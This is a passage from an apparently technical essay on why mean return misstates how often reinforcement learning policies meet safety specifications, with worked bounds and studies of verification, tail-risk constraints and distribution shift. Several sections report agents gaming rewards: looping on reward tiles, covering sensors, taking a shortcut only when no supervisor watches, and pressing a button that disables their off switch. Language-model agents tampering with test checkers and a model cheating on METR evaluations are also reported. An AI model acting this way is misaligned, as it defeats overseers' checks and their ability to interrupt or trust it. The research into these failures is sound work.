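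Gros, Groß and colleagues drew heat maps of mean return and the probability of reaching the goal from each start cell, for a policy trained with this reward. The two were correlated, and both had large areas of poor performance. The researchers point out that crashes are more tolerable under the reward than under goal probability, and that the colours don't show this because the maps use different scales. By the arithmetic above, without discounting, a policy with a mean return of 40 from a given cell might reach the goal 60% of the time and crash 40% of the time, or reach the goal 40% of the time and never crash.

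They then used goal probability to steer the training. After the first 10,000 episodes, and again after every further 10,000, they stopped to estimate the current policy's goal probability $E_i$ from each start cell $i$. One version of the method changed where later episodes began, choosing cell $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$1 - E_i + 0.2.$$

A cell with a goal probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9, and a cell with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.3, so the agent starts three times as often from the weaker cell. The 0.2 ensures that the agent still sometimes starts from strong cells, so that it doesn't forget them. The other version didn't change the start cells but replayed stored experience from weak cells more often.

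With DQN, steering raised the average goal probability on two of the three tracks and made no difference on the third, which has a simpler layout. The gains were mostly larger in dead-end streets, where the car has to drive away from the goal before it can approach it. With dueling DQN, a variant of DQN, the average on the most difficult track hardly changed, but the goal probability in dead ends clearly improved. An actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a critic side by side, improved on one of two tracks but still did much worse than the other methods on both.

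These results are limited evidence about the reward. The reward never changed, so a circling car still had a higher value than one that reached the goal 30% of the time. Steering changed only the experience the agent learned from, and cells with a low goal probability mostly had a low return as well. In a separate experiment, steering by return also improved the weak areas. But the researchers compared goal probability only between goal-steered and unsteered agents, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using goal probability and how much from extra practice in difficult places. They also trained each agent several times and reported roughly the best result, which tends to overstate every method's performance.

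### A hidden score beside the reward

On the Racetrack, the researchers wanted reward and goal probability to agree. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small environments designed to make the two differ. The agent receives an ordinary reward, and the researchers score the same episodes with a performance function hidden from the agent. They trained two agents that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow (an improved DQN), for a million steps in each environment.

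In four of the five environments where the two functions differ, both agents learned to earn a high return but performed badly on the hidden score. One is a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Instead of completing laps, the agents went back and forth over a single arrow, which earns just as much. In another, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and both agents put a bucket over their heads that made all the plants look watered. In a third, they pushed a box to a spot where nobody could move it back, because only reaching the goal earned reward.

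In the fourth environment, the reward subtracts 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way. Both agents learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. If the shortcut saves $k$ steps at one point each, this raises average return by $k/2$ and lowers average performance by $15 - k/2$, compared with never taking it. For a shortcut of four steps, return rises by 2 and performance falls by 13.

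The fifth environment contains an off switch. The agent's path to the goal crosses a cell that stops it for the rest of the episode half of the time, and a button off the path disables this mechanism. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the direct route took 10 steps and the route past the button 14, the agent would earn $50 - 14 = 36$ by pressing the button and an average of

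$$\tfrac{1}{2}(50-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -30$$

by leaving it alone. A2C learned to press it. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as theory predicted, although this required a small change to the way it learned from overridden actions.

Performance in these environments is a graded score, so it doesn't measure how often an agent met a specification. Bacchiani rebuilt three of them and measured that frequency. In the off-switch environment, the specification was to reach the goal without pressing the button, which no policy can do more than half of the time. Agents trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs, and their probability of meeting the specification was zero. Agents trained on rewards derived from the specification didn't press it in any of 50 runs and reached the maximum probability of 0.5.

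In another of the rebuilt environments, a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin is worth 5 points, but drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random. The policy with the highest return avoids the whisky, so the task reward ranks the right policy first, yet only 27 of 50 runs learned a policy that always met the specification. More training fixed this. It would not fix the problem in the off-switch environment, where a better learner presses the button more reliably. Leike and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017. They noted that an agent earns more reward by overcoming an obstacle in its environment, so training encourages it to do so, while a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. They concluded that faulty rewards should probably have priority in safety research.

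Leike and colleagues accept the objection that it's unfair to judge an agent by a score it can't see, but say they chose this set-up because designers of real systems also leave things out of their rewards.

### Rewards learned from data

When designers can't write down a suitable reward, they can train a model to predict it from examples that people have scored or compared. A low average error on such examples, the natural check on the model, doesn't guarantee a good policy.

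Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explains why, in a summary of a 2025 conference paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three other co-authors. The model is accurate where it had plenty of data, and the agent then looks for whatever behaviour the model scores highest, which may be behaviour the data barely covered. The paper measures the damage by regret, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1:

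$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}.$$

For example, suppose people score recorded cart routes, and one record in a thousand goes through a corridor reserved for staff. The true reward is 1 for the best permitted route and 0 for the corridor. The learned model is exactly right about every permitted route but gives the corridor 1.01. Its average error is

$$0.001 \times 1.01 \approx 0.001,$$

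which would look excellent in any test on the recorded data. A policy trained on this model drives through the corridor in every episode, and its regret is 1. The mechanism resembles the overestimation in Q-learning.

In principle, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy if the data cover every possible transition. In the cart example, the error would have to be below 0.001. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest transition, and a task with a million different transitions must have at least one with a probability of one in a million or less.

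Choosing the data more carefully may not help either. If there were 2,000 separate bad routes with no steps in common, at least one of them would make up 0.05% of the data or less, however the designer distributed the examples. The paper proves that, for a given tolerance, no dataset is safe if there are enough such alternatives. It also shows that the guarantee can fail when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does for chatbots. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, except in a style that hardly appears in the training data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

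All of these results describe the worst case. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model is compatible with the permitted error, even if no real training run would produce that model. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than its worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. In the cart example, labels from the trained policy's own episodes would help a great deal, because all of those episodes go through the corridor.

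### Language models that pass the tests

Agents built on language models often learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts *AI Safety Gridworlds* to such agents by turning its grid tasks into text. It finds that models earn a high visible reward and a lower hidden one before any further training. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the models are competent from the start, so they settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover a safer one.

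In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can earn its reward either by solving a small programming task or by tampering with the code that checks the answer. When about 1.2% of the examples the model was first trained to imitate showed such tampering, reinforcement learning made the tampering more frequent. The training reward rose while the rate of real solutions collapsed. A developer who chose the version with the highest training reward would have picked one that had largely stopped solving the task.

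How often a policy cheats depends on its training tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models trained on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes and then attempted a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task, so that only cheating passes them. The models exploited the tests in 52% and 13% of cases, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after training on ordinary coding tasks. The training with loopholes also made the models better at solving the benchmark's problems honestly once the researchers had corrected the tests.

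Measuring the gap directly requires a second, stricter check that never influences training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a leaky evaluator that supplies the reward and a strict one that audits the same programs. If 90% of the programs passed the leaky evaluator and 60% passed the strict one, at least 30% would have passed the leaky evaluator only because of the leak.

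The same choice between a lenient and a strict score can reverse a comparison between finished models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind that model under METR's normal rule but far ahead if cheating counts as success.

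The 270-hour figure means little in itself, since only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. These are also test results rather than training rewards, but a training process that scored the tasks by the lenient rule would count every undetected trick as a success.

### Specifications that a policy meets without trying

A stricter check doesn't help if the specification also accepts behaviour its author didn't want. In Bacchiani's grid world with two routes to the goal, the route that avoids the event satisfies the reset rule only because the rule never applies. A reward built from the formula gives both routes the same value, so a policy can maximise that reward without taking the route with the reset.

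Bacchiani tests for this by making the reset impossible on paper and checking whether a successful episode would still satisfy the formula. If it would, the clause made no difference to that episode. The vacuity of a clause $\psi$ under a policy is then

$$V_\psi(\pi) = 1 - \Pr(\psi \text{ made a difference} \mid \tau \models \varphi).$$

It is 0 if the clause mattered in every successful episode and 1 if it never did.

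In 50 training runs with each type of reward, policies trained with the 0/1 reward had vacuity averaging 0.24 higher than other policies with similar return and satisfaction, while those trained with the graded reward averaged about 0.17 lower. Both rewards have the same set of best policies, so this difference must come from how the agents learned. Bacchiani found the pattern in only one small environment, although it persisted when the learning algorithm and its settings changed. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the situation that calls for a maintenance visit, whatever the reward, so the runs didn't show whether any of them would make the visit.

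Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, retraining and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. A policy that always satisfies the formula with the clause also always satisfies the weaker formula without it, so it is among the best policies under both rewards. A difference between the two runs may therefore only reflect which of several equally good policies each run happened to produce.

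Vacuous satisfaction isn't always a defect. The owner of the warehouse may be pleased if the cart avoids the aisle where people walk. The trouble comes when someone takes the satisfaction rate as evidence about a situation that hardly ever occurred. Suppose the specification says that the cart must stop within a second whenever a person steps in front of it, and the cart completes 1,000 episodes without a violation. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate per episode is 0.3%. If a person stepped in front of it in only 20 of those episodes, the bound on its failure rate in that situation is

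$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the situation to occur. With 1,000 staged encounters and no failures, the developer could lower that bound to 0.3% as well. It would take about 50,000 episodes for that many encounters to happen by chance.

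## Whether an average can reveal rare violations

Suppose the reward is correct, so that every violation lowers the return and no other rewarded behavior conflicts with the specification. The trained policy then earns a mean return close to the maximum. Some episodes may still violate the specification, and the mean limits how many do only if each violation lowers the return by enough.

### What a high mean rules out

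Let $G_{\max}$ be the highest possible return, $J$ the policy's mean return and $p$ the probability that an episode violates the specification. Assume that every violation costs at least $D$, so that a violating episode earns at most $G_{\max}-D$. The shortfall $G_{\max}-G$ is never negative, and it is at least $D$ in a fraction $p$ of episodes. Its average is therefore at least $pD$, which gives

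$$p \le \frac{G_{\max}-J}{D}.$$

This is Markov's inequality, applied to the shortfall.

CartPole, a standard test task, makes a good example. A cart has to balance a pole by moving left and right, and it earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. Let the specification be that neither happens in the first 200 steps. A violating episode earns at most 200 points, so it costs at least 300. With a mean return of 496,

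$$p \le \frac{500-496}{300} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The inequality also holds for a finite sample. If 1,000 test episodes average 496 points, at most 13 of them can have ended within the first 200 steps. The bound is most useful to readers of a paper that reports only the mean, since anyone who has the episodes can count the violations.

A mean of 496 is also compatible with no violations at all, because a policy that always drops the pole at step 496 has the same mean. The bound gets weaker as the specification covers later, cheaper failures:

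| Specification | Least cost of a violation | Bound at a mean of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in the first 200 steps | 300 | 1.3% |
| No failure in the first 400 steps | 100 | 4% |
| No failure in the first 490 steps | 10 | 40% |
| No failure in the first 496 steps | 4 | 100% |

Anything else that lowers the return also weakens the bound. If the warehouse cart loses 0.1 points per step and needs about 100 steps for a delivery, flawless episodes fall 10 points short of the maximum. If a crash subtracts 50 points, the bound on the crash rate can't drop below 20%.

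The designer could penalize violations very heavily, which strengthens the bound in theory but makes the mean much harder to estimate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car company for which a single crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each mile earns 1 point and each crash loses 100 million, a car that crashes once every 50 million miles has a true mean of about $1 - 2 = -1$ point per mile, so the company shouldn't deploy it. But a test drive of a million miles has a 98% chance of passing without a crash, and the measured mean would then be exactly 1.

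### Six policies that nearly always balance the pole

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) compared mean return with formal proofs of safety on CartPole. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds a certain number. A tree therefore divides the states into boxes, each with a single action. This suits reachability analysis, because the verifier can cut the set of reachable states along the edges of the boxes and move each piece forward under its box's action.

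Three of 21 trees copied from a trained neural network and three of 32 policies trained directly as trees were selected for verification, each with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. The verifier could not prove that any of the six avoids failure for 200 steps from every permitted start, and for one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. All six passed a check of 10 steps, the length that earlier work on tree policies had verified.

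A policy may meet its specification even when no proof has been found, so König and colleagues also looked for actual failures. They found episodes that violated the specification before step 200 for two of the six policies. For one of these, a tree ten levels deep, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to such a failure.

The average return was a good guide to how often this policy failed, but not to whether it was safe from every start. A true mean of at least 490 limits the violation rate to 3.3%, and the measured rate was about one in 8 million. The failures lowered the mean by at most 0.00006 points, and a test of 1,000 episodes would have had a 0.012% chance of including a failure.

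Whether such failures matter depends on how many runs there are and where they start. At a million runs a day from random starts, the policy would fail about once every eight days. But nothing in this version of CartPole is random after the start, so a user who always started from one of those 12 states would see a failure every time.

König and colleagues also conclude that return doesn't rank the policies by safety, but they compare return with the number of steps the verifier could prove safe, not with the violation rate. For some policies that number is only a lower bound, because the verifier ran out of memory. It also depends on how finely the verifier divides the start region. In a separate check on 18 CartPole policies, the researchers split the part of the start region that had caused the first alarm into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece was safe beyond the step of the original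 alarm. They give a violation rate only for the ten-level tree, so their comparison can't show whether policies with higher returns have fewer violations.

The method is mainly meant to repair policies. When the verifier finds a set of states that may violate the specification, the method traces the set back ten steps and starts half of the new training episodes there. Over 48 runs on CartPole, the average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without the traced-back starts, the same procedure reached an average of at least 85.2. No run reached a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

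Mean return, by contrast, fell from 496 to 423 with the traced-back starts and to 477 without them. For the policies with the longest proofs, the Markov bound on the violation rate rose from 1.3% to 26%. The likely reason for the lower return, according to König and colleagues, is that the new training episodes end at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. A policy that drops the pole at step 350 loses 150 points without violating the specification, so the lower mean doesn't show that violations became more common.

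### A deadline with little effect on the return

In MountainCarContinuous, a car in a valley must swing back and forth to gain enough energy to reach the top of a hill. König and colleagues required the car to get there within 200 steps. Before fine-tuning, their 12 trained policies had a mean return of 84, but the verifier could prove on-time arrival for only 55.7% of the start regions on average. After fine-tuning, the mean return was 92.

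Most of the missing proofs here reflect real failures. In a check with larger start regions, the researchers simulated 1,024 episodes from each of 2,737 regions without a proof, and 98.6% of those regions had at least one episode that missed the deadline. Some starts in an unproven region may still succeed, so if starts are spread evenly, 55.7% is a lower bound on the average satisfaction probability.

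The return and the specification used different time limits. Episodes could last up to 999 steps when the researchers measured the return, so a car that arrived at step 300 missed the deadline but still earned the reward for reaching the goal. The reward favours quick arrival, but arriving late can still reduce the return only slightly. Suppose the highest return is 100 and every late arrival scores at least 5 points less. A mean of 84 then gives an upper bound of 16/5, or 320%, on the fraction of late arrivals, which doesn't exclude any possible violation rate.

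Violations may be common on this task, but the return barely penalises them, whereas in CartPole they were too rare to affect the mean. Fine-tuning helped much more on this task. It produced a policy with a full proof in 53 of 60 runs, and this time the return also rose.

### Unsafe decisions behind a steady success rate

Earlier work had found policies whose safety got worse while the usual measures of performance stayed high. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map. The robot receives 19 distance readings and the target's direction and distance, then turns left, turns right or goes straight. One safety property required it to turn right if one obstacle was close on its left and another was in front, wherever the target was.

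The safe rate measured safety as the share of inputs covered by a safety property for which the network chose a permitted action. The success rate was the share of recent episodes in which the robot completed a correct trajectory. Late in training, around epoch 25,000, the safe rate dropped while the success rate stayed high. The researchers observed that the robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

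The safe rate weights every input equally, however rarely the robot encounters it, so it isn't the probability of a collision. If the network chose badly on 20% of the dangerous inputs, but the robot encountered those inputs in only one episode in 1,000, the success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The drop in the safe rate shows that the network had become worse at handling certain situations, and the steady success rate suggests that those situations were rare or that the robot usually recovered from them.

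Corsi and colleagues estimated the safe rate by sampling. In one comparison, the true range of a network's output was about 0.0091 wide. A formal tool computed a width of 11, which is safe but too wide to be useful, and their method computed 0.0063 from 20 sampled inputs. The sampled range is much closer to the true one, but it is too narrow, so it can miss a violation. The safe rate also has to be read together with success, because it was high even at the start of training, when the robot mostly stayed still or close to where it began. In their CartPole experiment, the safe rate followed a similar trend to the reward.

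### Searching for failures

Most episodes in random testing cover situations that the policy handles well. To find the difficult ones, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict, for each starting condition $x$, the probability $f(x)$ that the episode ends in failure. The function $f$ is itself a value function, for an imaginary adversary that earns a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

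A good agent produces almost no failures from which a predictor can learn. After 300,000 episodes of training, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluation as long as the training would have produced about three falls. The predictor was therefore trained on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell much more often.

With the predictor, making the humanoid fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, finding a collision took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Most of the gain came from the predictor, because repeating the starting conditions that had led to falls during training still took about 10,000 episodes to make the humanoid fall.

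A search like this finds failures but doesn't reveal how common they are, because it deliberately picks bad starts. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result by how much more or less often its start occurs in normal use. Suppose 1% of the warehouse cart's starts are difficult, and the developer uses them for half of 1,000 test episodes. If there are 10 failures, all from difficult starts, each gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and the estimated failure rate is

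$$\hat p = \frac{10\times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.02\%.$$

An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would produce 0.2 failures on average, and usually none. The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being drawn. But a poor predictor makes the estimate unstable. In the example, one failure from an easy start would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures from difficult starts. The estimate is most precise when the developer weights each start's normal frequency by the square root of its failure probability, so that a start 100 times as risky as another with the same normal frequency is drawn 10 times as often.

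The method assumes that the finished agent and its earlier versions fail in similar ways, but Corsi and colleagues' robot began to pass close to obstacles only late in training. A predictor trained on the robot's earlier versions might have directed the tests to other situations.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this assumption by searching the environment, the video game Super Mario Bros., instead of the agent's history. A search program first finds a way through the level and records the places where a wrong move leads to certain death. The tests then put a trained agent in those places and let it play for 40 steps. Every agent failed some tests. In the simplest set, the failure rate ranged from 10% for the safest agent to about 38% for the least safe.

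The same experiments provide some evidence that an average can indicate how often an agent fails. Across agents at four stages of training, the failure rate and the mean reward had a correlation of $-0.7$, so agents with higher rewards usually failed less often. This correlation is moderately strong, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and among agents with little training, the safest earned the least reward. The tests also started close to danger, which made failures common enough to have a large effect on the mean. The correlation could be weaker in ordinary play, where the agent is in danger less often.

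### Limits on average cost

Many researchers keep violations out of the reward and give them a separate cost. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard approach. They argue that a designer who uses a single reward has to guess how large the penalty for danger should be, and has no way to calculate it from the required level of safety. With a separate cost, the designer can state a limit $d$ directly. The agent maximises its mean return subject to

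$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, for example 1 when a robot is inside a hazardous area and 0 otherwise.

The limit still applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. In the worst case, 25 of every 26 episodes have a cost of 26 and the other has a cost of 0, so the mean is exactly 25 even though 96% of episodes exceed the limit.

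A guarantee that holds "with high probability" doesn't necessarily rule out rare violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm selects keeps its expected cost within the limit. The probability refers to randomness in the learning process, and the paper states that individual episodes may still exceed the limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about single actions and adds a component that limits each action's cost according to how much of the budget remains.

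Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the problem is for five standard algorithms on navigation tasks where a robot has to avoid hazards. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. For each trained policy, they ran 100 new episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. An algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19 on one task, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. Those ten account for 73% of the total cost, and the other 90 averaged about 5.7.

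Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, which used CPO, had a mean cost below the limit. The other eight exceeded it by a wide margin, so the mean alone was enough to reject them. CPO had a return of only 2.9 on a task where three of the other algorithms earned about 25. The experiment shows that a policy can meet the average limit and still have episodes with very high cost, but this is only one example, averaged over three training runs.

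A designer can make a limit on average cost guarantee a frequency by choosing the cost and the limit for that purpose. Let $K$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Every violating episode has at least one, so

$$\Pr(K \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[K].$$

Keeping the average number of unsafe steps per episode below 0.01 keeps the violation probability below 1%, because every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for discounted costs, where unsafe steps late in the episode count for less. With 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.9999, limiting the average discounted cost to 0.01 keeps the violation probability to at most about 1.1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same limit guarantees nothing, because an unsafe last step adds only 0.00004 to the discounted cost.

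A limit on the average number of unsafe steps can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that spends 20 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 200, and none in the others, has a violation probability of 0.5%, which meets the 1% requirement. But it averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, ten times the limit of 0.01, so training would rule it out.

### Maximising the chance of reaching a threshold

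Another reply is to replace the average in the training objective with the probability the developer cares about. In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) trains the agent to maximise the probability that its return reaches a chosen threshold. His main example is a driver who wants the best chance of arriving on time. Suppose one route always takes 28 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes on 80% of days and 45 minutes on the rest. The second route is faster on average, at 25 minutes, but a driver who must arrive within 30 minutes should take the first.

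As with any deadline, the best action depends on how much time is left. A driver who is running late may have to gamble on a road that is usually faster but less predictable. Farhi therefore adds the return still needed, $b$, to the state. Without a discount, the highest achievable probability of reaching the threshold satisfies

$$q(s,b,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q(s',\,b-r,\,a'),$$

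where $r$ is the reward for the step, and $q$ is 1 at the end of an episode if $b \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. This is the 0/1 reward for meeting a specification, with the threshold as the specification, so standard learning algorithms apply. The extra number in the state does the job that the automaton did for temporal-logic formulas.

An episode that includes a violation can still have a return above the threshold. Suppose the warehouse cart earns 100 for a delivery and up to 20 more for speed, and loses 15 for hitting a shelf. With a threshold of 100, a delivery that earns the full speed bonus but hits a shelf scores 105 and counts as a success. Ray and colleagues object to return thresholds because they combine performance and safety in one number. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) treats performance and safety separately, maximising return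 while requiring the total cost to stay within its budget with a stated probability, such as 99%. The policy must again take the episode's history into account.

Averages can hide rare successes as well. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette, 2026) addresses tasks such as writing fast code, where a policy can make many attempts and needs only one excellent result. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The paper's method instead maximises the average of the logarithm of that probability, so doubling the chance of an outstanding result from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as doubling the chance of an ordinary one from 40% to 80%. This helps a developer who needs one success in many attempts, which is a different aim from preventing one failure in many runs.

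### Averaging only the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming's average over the ten worst of 100 episodes estimates the conditional value at risk, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. An upper limit on CVaR also limits how often the cost exceeds that limit. For example, if a policy's $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is at most 25, fewer than 10% of its episodes cost more than 25. If 10% or more did, each of the worst 10% would cost more than 25, and so would their average.

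*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) relates the measure to the ordinary mean. For costs that are never negative,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

With a mean cost of 19, CPO could have a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of up to 190, and the measured value was 139. Reducing the mean to 2.5 would guarantee a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of at most 25, but the agent might not be able to perform its task at that level.

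Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks, including some that used CVaR during training, but apparently none worked. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell to almost nothing while the ten worst episodes still far exceeded the cost limit. Results were better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. On the two running tasks with the worst initial results, several methods brought the CVaR within the limit and kept a good return, including an ordinary limit on average cost set lower than the real one. The researchers suggest that the results differed because the running robots could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and successful, while safe episodes on the navigation tasks were either rare or earned little.

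CVaR is still an average, but over only the worst episodes. A policy with a cost of 200 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the others has a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 20, so it meets the limit of 25 even though its worst episode has a cost eight times the limit. A smaller $\alpha$ would reveal this, but the estimate would then use fewer episodes. For the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starts, averaging only the worst 10% of episodes makes the failures' effect on the average ten times larger, but still at most 0.0006 points out of 500.

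## Whether training conditions resemble deployment

A policy can fail often once its surroundings change, even if its value estimate is accurate, its reward is faithful, and it had no failures in thousands of test episodes. Part (c) of the gap is the difference between satisfaction in deployment and satisfaction in training. In the warehouse cart example, it accounted for 0.18 of the 0.27 gap.

### What can change

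Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five components that can differ between training and deployment, and a warehouse cart could encounter changes in all of them. The cart may start from a new loading bay (start states), have a scratched camera lens (observations), run its network on a cheaper chip (implementation) or have worn brakes (dynamics), and its owner may change how deliveries earn reward (reward).

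The chip matters because it may round numbers more coarsely (quantisation). Suppose the network values two actions at 2.3 and 2.4, and the chip rounds to the nearest half. Both values become 2.5, so the agent can no longer rank the actions by value. Discount factors close to 1 make this more likely, because values then differ very little between neighbouring states.

Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a 30-by-30 grid world, where an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings has to reach a target among ten obstacles. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO for 400 episodes and made the change after episode 250. The DQN figures below are averages over five runs. In the right-hand column, the whole difference is attributed to the last 150 episodes, because all conditions share the same first 250.

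| Change | Mean success over 400 episodes | Approximate loss after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.687 | – |
| Implementation: coarser rounding of action values | 0.639 | 0.13 |
| Dynamics: obstacles start to move | 0.616 | 0.19 |
| Reward: different amounts for moves, collisions and the target | 0.594 | 0.25 |
| Start states: right edge instead of bottom edge | 0.522 | 0.44 |
| Observations: view displaced by one cell in each direction | 0.479 | 0.55 |

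The order depends on the algorithm. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but they harmed PPO the most. The displaced view had only a small effect on PPO.

These agents kept learning after the change, so the losses combine the initial damage with any later recovery or further decline. A frozen policy would have behaved differently. The clearest difference would have come after the change of reward, which would not have affected a frozen policy's success.

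Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results for frozen policies from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of visual changes. On tasks with a simulated robotic hand, a method called VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time in training and another, SVEA, about 51% (both figures are estimates from published plots). After a mild change to the scene's colours, VRL3 never succeeded, while SVEA still succeeded 42% of the time. After a mild change of camera position, VRL3 succeeded 61% of the time and SVEA 42%. Training success therefore predicted which method would do better after the camera change, but not after the colour change.

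Some shifts are hard to detect from the agent's observations. In an example by Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 during training. In deployment it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera now mirrors the image, so the robot still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes. A monitor that only counts what the camera shows at the start would not detect the change, although the mirrored movements might reveal it once the robot acts.

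### How much a small change can matter

A limit on how much the dynamics change also limits how much less often the policy meets its specification. Suppose the policy, start states and observations stay the same, and $H$ steps are enough to decide whether an episode meets the specification. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the transition probabilities in training and deployment are at most $e$ apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any event. Then the probability of meeting the specification is at most $He$ lower in deployment than in training.

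Now imagine one episode in each environment, side by side. While both are in the same state, their random outcomes can be paired so that they also share the next state with probability at least $1-e$. They remain identical for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. Identical episodes either both meet the specification or both violate it, so

$$|S_{\text{dep}} - S_{\text{train}}| \le 1-(1-e)^H.$$

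With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 200$, the bound is 18 percentage points. A policy that meets its specification 99% of the time in training could meet it as little as 81% of the time in deployment.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If deployment adds a 0.1% chance per step that the brakes fail and the cart crashes, a cart that never crashed in 200-step training episodes will crash in about 18% of deployment episodes of the same length. If the distribution of start states also differs, by $e_0$, the right-hand side becomes $1-(1-e_0)(1-e)^H$.

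To limit the loss to one percentage point over 200 steps, $e$ has to be at most about 0.00005. In the brake example, showing with 95% confidence that faults are that rare takes about 60,000 fault-free steps, or 300 episodes. But 300 clean episodes with the real brakes would also bound the crash rate itself at about 1%, so measuring $e$ first wouldn't save any testing.

The bound doesn't help with many physical changes. In a simulator without randomness, a slightly heavier robot ends each step in a slightly different position. Any difference in position, however small, makes $e$ equal to 1, and the bound then allows any change in satisfaction. Finding out whether a policy still meets its specification with the extra weight takes an experiment.

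### Mass, friction and noisy sensors

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies as a buyer would who could run them but not inspect them. Its three simulated tasks used a four-legged "ant", a car and a point-like robot. PPO and TRPO trained policies for reward alone, while the Lagrangian versions of both also trained them to keep the average safety cost within 25. An episode failed if the robot didn't complete its task or accumulated a safety cost above 100. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes per condition and passed only if the exact upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

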